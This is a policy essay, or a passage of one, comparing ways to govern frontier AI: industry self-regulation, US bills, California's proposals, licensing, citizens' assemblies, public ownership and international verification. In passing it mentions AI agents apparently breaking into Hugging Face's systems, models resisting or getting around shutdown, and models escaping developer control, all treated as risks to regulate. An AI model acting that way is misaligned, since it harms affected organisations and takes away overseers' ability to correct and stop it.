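Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined.

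The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Federal law also requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that is expelled can no longer do that business. A developer could leave the AI authority and continue training models.

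The AI companies had originally wanted federal oversight too. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The government is therefore partly responsible for the lack of a public supervisor, though the companies might not have accepted one with power to overrule them.

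### Whether self-regulation is faster and better informed

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they can be made quickly. Companies signed the White House accord less than 11 weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. During that time, developers went from building chatbots that most people had never heard of to building agents that could break into other companies' systems.

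Cato adds that a voluntary agreement can change as the technology does, while a detailed law may lock in one approach. It would rather let developers choose their own auditors than have the government license auditors. It argues that even without binding rules, audits would help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident.

Companies also know more than officials about their own systems. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's online essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* acknowledged that the United States relied mostly on faith in the developers. The writer still opposed mandatory standards at that time, doubting that policymakers could design good ones. A review of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives this doubt some support, since it found that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that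 do not yet exist.

The lack of good tests also limits voluntary audits, since an auditor chosen by a company has no better methods than a government auditor. Legislators can address this by requiring a result, such as adequate protection against catastrophe, and letting specialists update the tests. A company's better knowledge does not help the public if the company can withhold it. California's attorney general learned of many more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed because he could issue subpoenas.

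Speed matters less if an agreement does not last or does not cover everyone. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause less than three years after making it. Cato concedes that a new developer could ignore an accord it never signed, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that courts might later treat as the industry standard. It also objects that the accord sets no limits on how the government may punish a signatory. A statute could fix both problems by binding every developer above a certain size and limiting what officials may do.

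Officials can also work quickly once they decide to. California's experts produced detailed recommendations in only two months. Getting a legislature to adopt them takes longer, and that is also when opponents and the public can object. A voluntary agreement seems most useful as a stopgap during that time. The accord's signatories apparently take a similar view, since its text says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

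### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed many laws since the July breach. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) in the week OpenAI told the public about the breach. Under the bill, the government would license competing private organisations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this model, praised the bill but wanted officials to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

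Other bills address emergencies and incident reporting. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to resist being shut down. Commerce would have to alert congressional leaders to the most serious incidents within 48 hours, as Moran explained in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

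A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

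The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU uses the same threshold to decide which models need extra precautions. By most estimates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, exceeded it, so the pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

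On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act and asked for advice on its text. The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could pass stricter laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Kornbluh, who supports stronger regulation, says the Act would also have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use.

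Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

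| Proposal | Main duty for developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Get safeguards checked by licensed verifiers | When catastrophe is imminent |
| **Lieu's bill** | Keep a working kill switch | Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| **AI Incident Reporting Act** | Report within seven days | None; it concerns reporting |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Get federal approval before deployment | Immediate pause on advanced development, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
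| **SAFE AI Act (outline)** | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents | In serious and immediate danger |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Test models and admit registered evaluators | A judge, at Commerce's request |

Most of these proposals let officials stop a model only in an emergency, so officials must first know that one is happening. A kill switch would not have helped during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Rules that apply before and during testing would have been more likely to help.

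Anthropic seems to be moving in that direction. On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that included mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." A company that helps write the rules for its own industry is setting the agenda in the way that worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. But parts of this outline would constrain Anthropic more than any current American law does.

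None of the bills has become law, and any that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will then have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 of the 435 representatives. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

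Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches, could attract majorities that large. Congress could also attach them to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign. The measures most likely to pass would therefore give officials more information and more power to act in an emergency, but companies would still decide what to train.

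### California's expert report

California's Government Operations Agency published the most detailed state proposal, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. Newsom had ordered it after the summer's incidents. The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, two of whom had worked in the White House. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, but he promoted the new recommendations, which would go further than that bill in several ways.

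Under a California proposal, state officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, withdraw the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

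Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would require a judge to agree before officials could stop a model. Letting officials act before a judge rules is safer if the danger is real and spreading quickly. It also does more harm if they are wrong, since hospitals and businesses may depend on the model. Fast court review would limit that harm but not remove it.

Some of the report's recommendations would apply before any emergency. The state would set baseline standards for both training and deployment, and licensed verifiers would test whether developers met them and give regulators unredacted findings. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The report also recommends allowing the government to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*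 (2026). Of all the recommendations, the cap comes closest to public control over what companies develop, though how much it restrained them would depend on the details.

The experts paid particular attention to who chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies because they want to be invited back. The report suggests the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself. The report's proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

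None of this is binding. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign those that pass. Congress could then override the resulting laws. Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including the rules that California's experts have just proposed.

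## Proposals to change who decides within a country

Five kinds of reform would take decisions about frontier AI away from company executives. The government could license dangerous work, ban it until the public consents, give formal power to citizens chosen by lottery, put public representatives on company boards, or own the laboratories itself. The table lists two versions of the citizens' body, which would control very different things.

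| Design | Decision that moves | Who would make it | Source of risk it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing agency** | Whether to train, use or release a dangerous model | Appointed officials | Costs that fall on other people; companies acting alone | Capture, or approval as a formality |
| **Prohibition until consent** | Whether anyone may build superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Races; companies acting alone | Nobody agrees on what is banned or how to lift the ban |
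| **Council that chooses constitutions** | Which values government AI follows | 100 citizens | Concentrated power, to a small extent | Companies adopt the values and race as before |
| **Assembly that can force a vote** | Whether legislators must vote on a dangerous step | Citizens, then the legislature | Costs that fall on other people | Legislators don't act, or overrule it carelessly |
| **Public board seats** | Anything the board votes on | Public directors | Costs that fall on other people; rivalry | The public's share of profits discourages pauses |
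| **Public laboratory** | Potentially everything | The government | Races, if it replaces the companies | Too much power for the executive |

### A licensing agency

Under most proposals before Congress, officials could stop a model only after showing that it was dangerous. A licensing agency would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that a step was safe enough before taking it.

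The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training run would produce a model its developer could not control. The run goes ahead if officials have to prove that this outcome is more likely than not, but not if the developer has to prove that its chance is below 1%. The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly allowing a dangerous run does 99 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one, then blocking is better whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Requiring officials to show that danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

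In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reposted by Ya Libnan. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

A licence would have to cover training and internal use as well as release, because a model can do damage before any customer has it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would have a new department monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. But the Los Angeles Times mentions a need for federal approval only before deployment.

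Licensing does less to discourage racing. In Gan's model, labs that had to spend more on safety responded by racing harder, and companies that needed licences might race to file their applications. The agency could weaken the incentive to file first by deciding all applications for a given level of capability on the same day.

A bigger difficulty is that developers may be unable to prove what the law requires. A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in 1,000 attempts under the same conditions. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests, and even those would prove little if the model behaved differently outside the tests. A strict agency might therefore refuse everything, while one under political pressure might accept any long document as proof. The law could reduce this problem by requiring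 proof of specific claims, such as that monitoring catches nearly all escape attempts that testers plant.

Companies would also object that licensing is slow. A standing agency with its own staff and tests can work faster than a committee assembled for each case. Deadlines also help, but the law must specify what happens when the agency misses one. Letting the developer go ahead, as the Gottheimer bill does, gives it a reason to make its documents hard to read, while making it wait leaves the agency little reason to hurry. A sensible compromise would let routine runs start when the deadline passes but make runs near a danger threshold wait for approval.

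Emergency powers could deal with dangers that appear between reviews. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. Officials can evidently act quickly when they already have the legal power. To limit abuse, an emergency order could expire after 14 days unless a court renewed it.

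The industry might capture the agency, particularly if officials expected to work for AI companies later. Making them wait before taking such jobs would help, as would letting the agency choose the evaluators. A president could capture it too. Austin points out that Trump put Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, on the task force that manages the government's relationship with AI companies while the commission was investigating them. One official at the commission said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely". Officials who thought this way would probably grant licences readily, regardless of the legal burden of proof.

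### Prohibition until the public consents

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban should be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

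Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the scientific condition well, since it resembles the test for a licence. The public condition goes further, because building a system would remain illegal if scientists agreed it was safe but the public still said no. Someone who cares only about preventing harm has little reason to want the public condition, but it follows naturally from the view that people have a right to decide.

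The statement does not explain how anyone would establish consent. Opinion polls are quick, but their results are easy to misread. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which could include people with no opinion and people who want to race under some rules.

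Congress could give consent by passing a law. U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March, takes this approach. It would stop construction until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. Those laws would have to include federal safety reviews and community approval, among other things, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. A vote in Congress is binding, and voters can punish members for it, but a law that passed by one vote would hardly show strong public support. Congress could also repeal the ban at any time without meeting either condition.

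The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, but other countries have combined referendums with deliberation by citizens. In April 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee studied its report, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The 13 months between the recommendation and the referendum would be slow for a decision about a single AI model, but reasonable for deciding whether to permit a whole class of systems.

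A similar procedure for superintelligence could start with a scientific panel, continue with a citizens' assembly and end with a vote in the legislature. The panel's voting rule would matter a great deal. If "broad consensus" meant unanimity among 20 scientists, and each independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a safe system, the panel would reject it 64% of the time. If four-fifths were enough, the panel would almost always approve it. Permission could also lapse after a couple of years, so that voters could reconsider in light of what had happened.

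Voters might choose faster development, especially if they thought China was about to win. If people have a right to decide, a well-informed majority that accepts the danger has exercised that right, at least over risks to itself. But if the prohibition was meant to reduce harm, it has failed. The statement partly guards against that failure because its scientific condition must be met however enthusiastic the public is.

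A prohibition would also be hard to define. Sanders and Casar's summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and prosecutors could argue that existing chatbots already do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, instead proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requiring approval for those above 10²². A numerical limit is easier to enforce, but it becomes less useful as better algorithms make AI more capable with the same computing power. The paper therefore proposes restricting some research on algorithms too.

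### Citizens' bodies with formal power

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, a representative group of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing on AI, they would choose three constitutions for models to follow. AI companies, research organisations and anyone who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions.

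The federal government would buy only models trained to follow one of the three constitutions. Developers could ignore the council if they gave up federal contracts, but Frazier thinks few would. He also expects large businesses to prefer models that meet the same standard. The federal testing centre would examine how each constitution worked in practice and could reconvene the council if new capabilities made one inadequate.

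The council would have real power over the character of government AI, which no company consultation has offered. It might help a little against the misuse of concentrated power, for instance by choosing a constitution under which government models refuse to help an official break the law. But the council would have no say over whether a company trained a more powerful model, how fast it worked or what made it stop, so a company could adopt all three constitutions and still race as before.

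Industry could also influence the result. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, and developers would write many of the candidate constitutions. Outsiders could propose one by collecting 100,000 signatures, but a group able to do that is likely to be well organised already. Letting critics of the industry prepare part of the briefing would be safer.

An assembly could deal with dangerous decisions directly if it had the power to force a legislative vote. The law could require the assembly to meet whenever a developer's tests suggested that a planned model might cross a danger threshold. If the assembly objected, legislators would have to hold a recorded vote by a fixed date on whether the work could continue. This would make it harder for them to avoid a difficult issue by never scheduling a vote.

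Sampling error is a good reason to leave the final decision to elected legislators. If 55% of the public supports a rule, 100 people chosen purely at random will contain a majority against it about 13% of the time. Balancing the selection by age, education and other traits reduces the problem, but one unrepresentative sample should probably not settle national policy. Legislators can also differ from the public, however, and their mistakes may last until the next election.

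Bogiatzis-Gibbons would go further and make the decisions of citizens' bodies binding, because he thinks participation otherwise risks becoming a cynical way to dispose of people's concerns. He proposes a national assembly to write general rules for AI. A successor would revise them, meeting at regular intervals rather than continuously so that it would not compete with parliament for legitimacy. Other bodies would make rules for particular fields, such as policing or social care.

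Most assembly members would lack technical expertise, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons would give them a secretariat of experts from several disciplines. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who previously worked on Meta's public forums, proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. This division is sensible, but experts can make important choices while carrying out the public's instructions. If an assembly decided that the chance of a catastrophe must be "very low", whoever turned those words into a test would in effect set the limit. The assembly should therefore see the proposed test, hear from experts who think it too weak or too strict, and approve it before it takes effect.

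Rose also expects such bodies to rebuild trust. He cites Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, and attributes the rise to new digital tools and changes in values and communication. But Taiwan also changed governments in 2016 and handled the start of the COVID-19 pandemic well, so public participation may explain only part of the rise.

### Public seats on company boards

Sanders has also proposed giving the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. His June 2026 bill would require companies with annual sales above $200 million to pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to taxpayers. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

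A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would use the shares to block decisions that harmed the public. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public would also have equal representation on each company's board.

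Public directors could insist that a company count harms to outsiders before approving a training run. They would also see confidential plans, which would partly answer the objection about trade secrets. Because the fund would own half of every large American developer, it would gain little when one took business from another. That could weaken the rivalry that drives races, but it might also lead the fund to tolerate high prices.

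However, the fund would give the public a financial stake in the industry's success. If it held $7 trillion in shares and a safety pause cut their value by a tenth, it would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 for every American. Politicians who had promised to spend the dividends on health care would have a strong reason to oppose the pause. OpenAI's Foundation has the same conflict of interest on a much smaller scale.

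Owning half of a company's stock would not automatically bring half the power, either. At Anthropic, someone who owned half of the Class A shares would have about a quarter of the votes on general matters, and the trust would still elect most of the directors. For control to match ownership, the law would have to override arrangements like these. Even then, boards meet too rarely to supervise daily research, and an equal split between public and private directors could produce deadlock. Deadlock would be useful for holding back a project that needs the board's approval, but it would be harmful if stopping a project required a vote, because the work would continue.

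Critics mostly fear political interference. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute wrote that Sanders "wants political control" over AI companies, according to Columbia Gorge News. *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* reports the publisher Steve Forbes's objection that government ownership would confuse the roles of regulator and participant and encourage favouritism. The Atomic Energy Commission's record partly supports his concern about confused roles.

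OpenAI has suggested giving the federal government a 5% stake instead. At the company's valuation of $852 billion earlier in the year, the stake would have been worth about $43 billion. It would share some of the profits with the public, but 5% of the votes could not block any decision. A better way to share control would be to give a public body a single special share with a veto over named decisions, such as starting a training run that might cross a danger threshold. The share would pay no dividends, so the body would have no financial reason to avoid using its veto.

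### Public laboratories and nationalisation

A government could build its own frontier laboratory or take over the existing ones. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left to oligarchs. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer replies that every major technological revolution has produced similar calls for political control. He is right that such calls are common, but governments do keep nuclear weapons under state control, and the history of such calls does not show whether AI should be treated the same way.

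A public laboratory that competed with the companies could make a race worse. When nobody knows any team's capability, μ is 1 and enmity is 0.4, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 50% risk of disaster with five teams and 58% with six. A public laboratory would be more useful if it stayed out of the race and instead studied safety, tested the companies' models and trained the experts a licensing agency would need.

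Nationalising every developer would end the race inside the country, but it would also give the government all the decisions, including those about secrecy and military use. Forethought's analysis of coups suggests that a head of state with exclusive control of the most capable systems might no longer need many people's cooperation to seize power.

A government would not necessarily be more careful, either. Austin recounts that in September 2026 Trump threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. If his administration had owned the laboratories, it could have ordered them to go faster. A later president might order them to slow down, but a design that depends on having a cautious president is a weak safeguard.

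To limit the executive, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests creating a body that could restrict or stop the government's own AI systems. The idea draws on the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate branch of government to supervise officials. Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan, which can impeach officials, audit agencies and order corrections. The legislature could appoint the new body's board, and the executive could remove members only for good cause. Bogiatzis-Gibbons acknowledges that US Supreme Court decisions make such independence harder to achieve in the United States.

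He would also forbid the government from hiding the existence of an entire AI system. Foreign spies are more likely than citizens to find out about a secret system, so the secrecy may mostly keep it from the people the government is supposed to serve. Under this rule, a nationalised project could keep its technical details classified, but the public would know that it existed and what it was for.

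### Rights that every design needs

An agency, assembly or public director would still depend on companies for most of its information. Three rights would make it harder for companies to withhold that information.

- **Incident disclosure.** Developers would have to report serious incidents during training and testing, as well as after release, to the supervising body and to anyone they had harmed.
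- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees and contractors could take evidence of danger directly to the supervising body without asking their employer, and the employer could not punish them for it.
- **Public access to evaluation results.** A public register would list each important evaluation, who carried it out, what threshold it tested and whether the model crossed it.

The register should not depend on people asking for information because, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out, freedom-of-information laws are little use to someone who does not know that a system exists. A register can also contain too little information to help. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms their city governments use, but he found no basic figures on accuracy or fairness for many systems.

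Some results would reveal trade secrets or help criminals. A developer could disclose that its model had found a way into a well-protected system without publishing the method. An assembly could have a few members with security clearance read the full report and tell the others whether the public summary was fair. Outsiders would have to trust those members, who would at least be independent of the company.

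### One training run under two designs

Suppose a company plans a four-month training run. Based on tests of a smaller model trained the same way, the company estimates a 30% chance that the full-sized model will cross a danger threshold by learning to break into well-protected computer systems without human help.

The table shows what would happen under a licensing agency and under an assembly that can force a vote. The deadlines are illustrative but match those in the Gottheimer bill.

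| | Licensing agency | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| **Who learns of the plan** | The agency, and the public through the register | The assembly, legislators, and the public through the register |
| **Who decides** | The agency's board, after evaluators it has chosen repeat the tests | 100 citizens; if most object, the legislature |
| **How long it takes** | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | 30 days if the assembly accepts the run, 60 if it objects |
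| **What happens if they disagree** | The company can appeal to a court, and the run waits | Legislators can overrule the assembly by law, and the run waits until they do |

The agency's evaluators repeat the tests and estimate a 45% chance of crossing the threshold. The board could refuse, or it could license the first month of training on condition that the company then stops, tests the partly trained model and shows that its security can contain it. If the company appeals, the judge considers whether the agency had good evidence and followed the law. A fast appeal might add another 30 days. If the agency's staff think the board has been too lenient, they publish their advice, and legislators can question the board about it.

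The assembly's members have already finished their briefing on AI. Evaluators spend two weeks on the tests, and the members then meet for six days to hear from the evaluators, the company and its critics. The members decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable with the safeguards on offer, rather than trying to work out for themselves whether the chance is 30% or 45%. If the members object, legislators have 30 days to vote.

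In the United States, overruling the assembly would normally take a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. Because the run waits until a law permits it, either chamber or the president could usually keep it on hold. If the run could instead go ahead unless a law forbade it, any one of them could usually let it proceed. Congress seldom passes a controversial law in 30 days, so the default rule might matter more than the assembly's recommendation.

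The same run would probably go ahead under Anthropic's draft bill. Registered evaluators, whom the company could pay, would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. But a 30% or 45% chance that a model will acquire a dangerous ability after months of training is hardly an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people. The company would not have to prove that the run was safe, and officials would have no case to bring to a judge.

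The company could still mislead both the agency and the assembly. If its engineers had first estimated a 60% chance and a manager had left that estimate out of the application, repeating the tests might not reveal the omission. An engineer with a protected right to contact the agency or the assembly could report it before the run began. But neither body could stop the company from moving the training to a country with no such rules.

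## Proposals for decisions that cross borders

Reforms within a single country would not give foreigners a say in the risks they face, and its government would still fear losing to a rival. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower progress but wrote that companies in democracies could not slow down by more than America's lead over China without Chinese projects pulling ahead, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

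That lead may not allow much of a slowdown. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the safer path to superhuman AI takes 51 months longer than racing does. If that delay is about right, a one-year lead would cover less than a quarter of it, and China would also have to slow down for the rest.

Neither government welcomed the idea. Eunews reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei had proposed coordinating with China where possible, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the slowdown was meant to keep China behind.

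### A global citizens' assembly

Later that month Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. They describe two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials answer calls for binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down. If both countries slowed down together, that excuse would disappear and the race between companies would be easier to stop.

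They think both races are stag hunts, so no world authority has to force anyone to slow down. Each side only needs assurance that the other is slowing down too, which requires verification and a witness everyone trusts.

The evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have given access could do some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use, so Landemore and Tang argue that their reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability levels that call for extra caution, but they have no shared benchmark. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

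A rough calculation shows why trusted inspectors might matter. Suppose two states agree to pause, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will comply. Inspectors catch 70% of violations and never accuse an innocent state. If they find nothing, each state's confidence that the other is complying rises to 83%. With the payoffs used earlier for a 12% risk of doom, a state should pause if it is at least 81% confident, so both would pause.

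Now suppose each state thinks there is an even chance that its rival controls the inspectors, who would then report no violations regardless of what they saw. A clean report raises each state's confidence that its rival is complying to only 70%. Both states race because they no longer trust the inspectors enough, even though the inspectors are as skilled as before.

An assembly could choose the people who inspect data centres, approve the thresholds and question the inspectors in public, though its members could not carry out the inspections themselves. A forum post, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a similar division of work. Specialists would diagnose urgent technical incidents, while an assembly would judge how much risk is tolerable, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether those officials acted legitimately.

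Landemore had described a longer process that August in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Given a few years, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ideally with local referendums, and finish with a global assembly. She doubted there was that much time, so she suggested a plan in stages. Language models would first collect and summarise public views, and people would check and correct the results. Local and national assemblies would follow where time allowed. Finally, a global assembly could "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier results (quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*). The assembly would settle the final text, but governments and companies would still have to decide whether to follow it.

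### The Global Assembly of 2021

Something like this has been tried once, on climate change. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly picked 100 places around the world by computer lottery, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations recruited several willing people near each place. A second lottery then selected one person per place, so that the 100 members roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, education and opinions about climate change.

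The members came from 49 countries and met online for 68 hours between October and December. Interpreters translated, and local hosts helped those who lacked a computer or a good connection. They wrote a declaration on how to respond to the climate crisis and presented an early version at the COP26 summit in Glasgow. An evaluation led by the political scientist Nicole Curato (2023) found that the assembly had little influence on the negotiations there.

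This is decent evidence that people with very different languages and schooling can deliberate together, and the European Union's experience supports it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by an advocate of such bodies, reports ten European citizens' panels with about 2,000 randomly selected members in total. But the 2021 assembly gave governments no reason to act on its conclusions, and they mostly didn't.

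### Money, pressure and compliance

Charities and the Scottish government helped to pay for the 2021 assembly. Finding a sponsor for an assembly on AI would be harder, because money from an AI company or from the US or Chinese government would damage the independence that is supposed to make it credible. The United Nations might be acceptable to more countries, but it moves slowly. In early 2024 Landemore wrote of plans to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at a UN summit that September. Six months after the summit, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described it as still being set up, with climate as its first subject.

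Members from authoritarian countries might not be able to speak freely. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, estimated that about 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, so an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 72 members from such countries. The danger would vary among them. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy, but Indians can criticise their government far more safely than Chinese people can. About 17 members would come from China, where climate change is a fairly safe subject, but a member who said that a Chinese company had broken an AI agreement might be accusing the state.

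Secret ballots, meetings abroad and keeping members' names private would help, but none would protect a member's family if the government learned who the member was. Anonymity also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the members are real and were chosen by lottery. Leaving authoritarian countries out would avoid the problem, but the Chinese government would have no reason to trust an assembly without Chinese members.

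The United States might object for a different reason. Only about four of the 100 members would be American, though the country has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times. American voters may not accept that four people represent them in a decision that could cost their companies so much.

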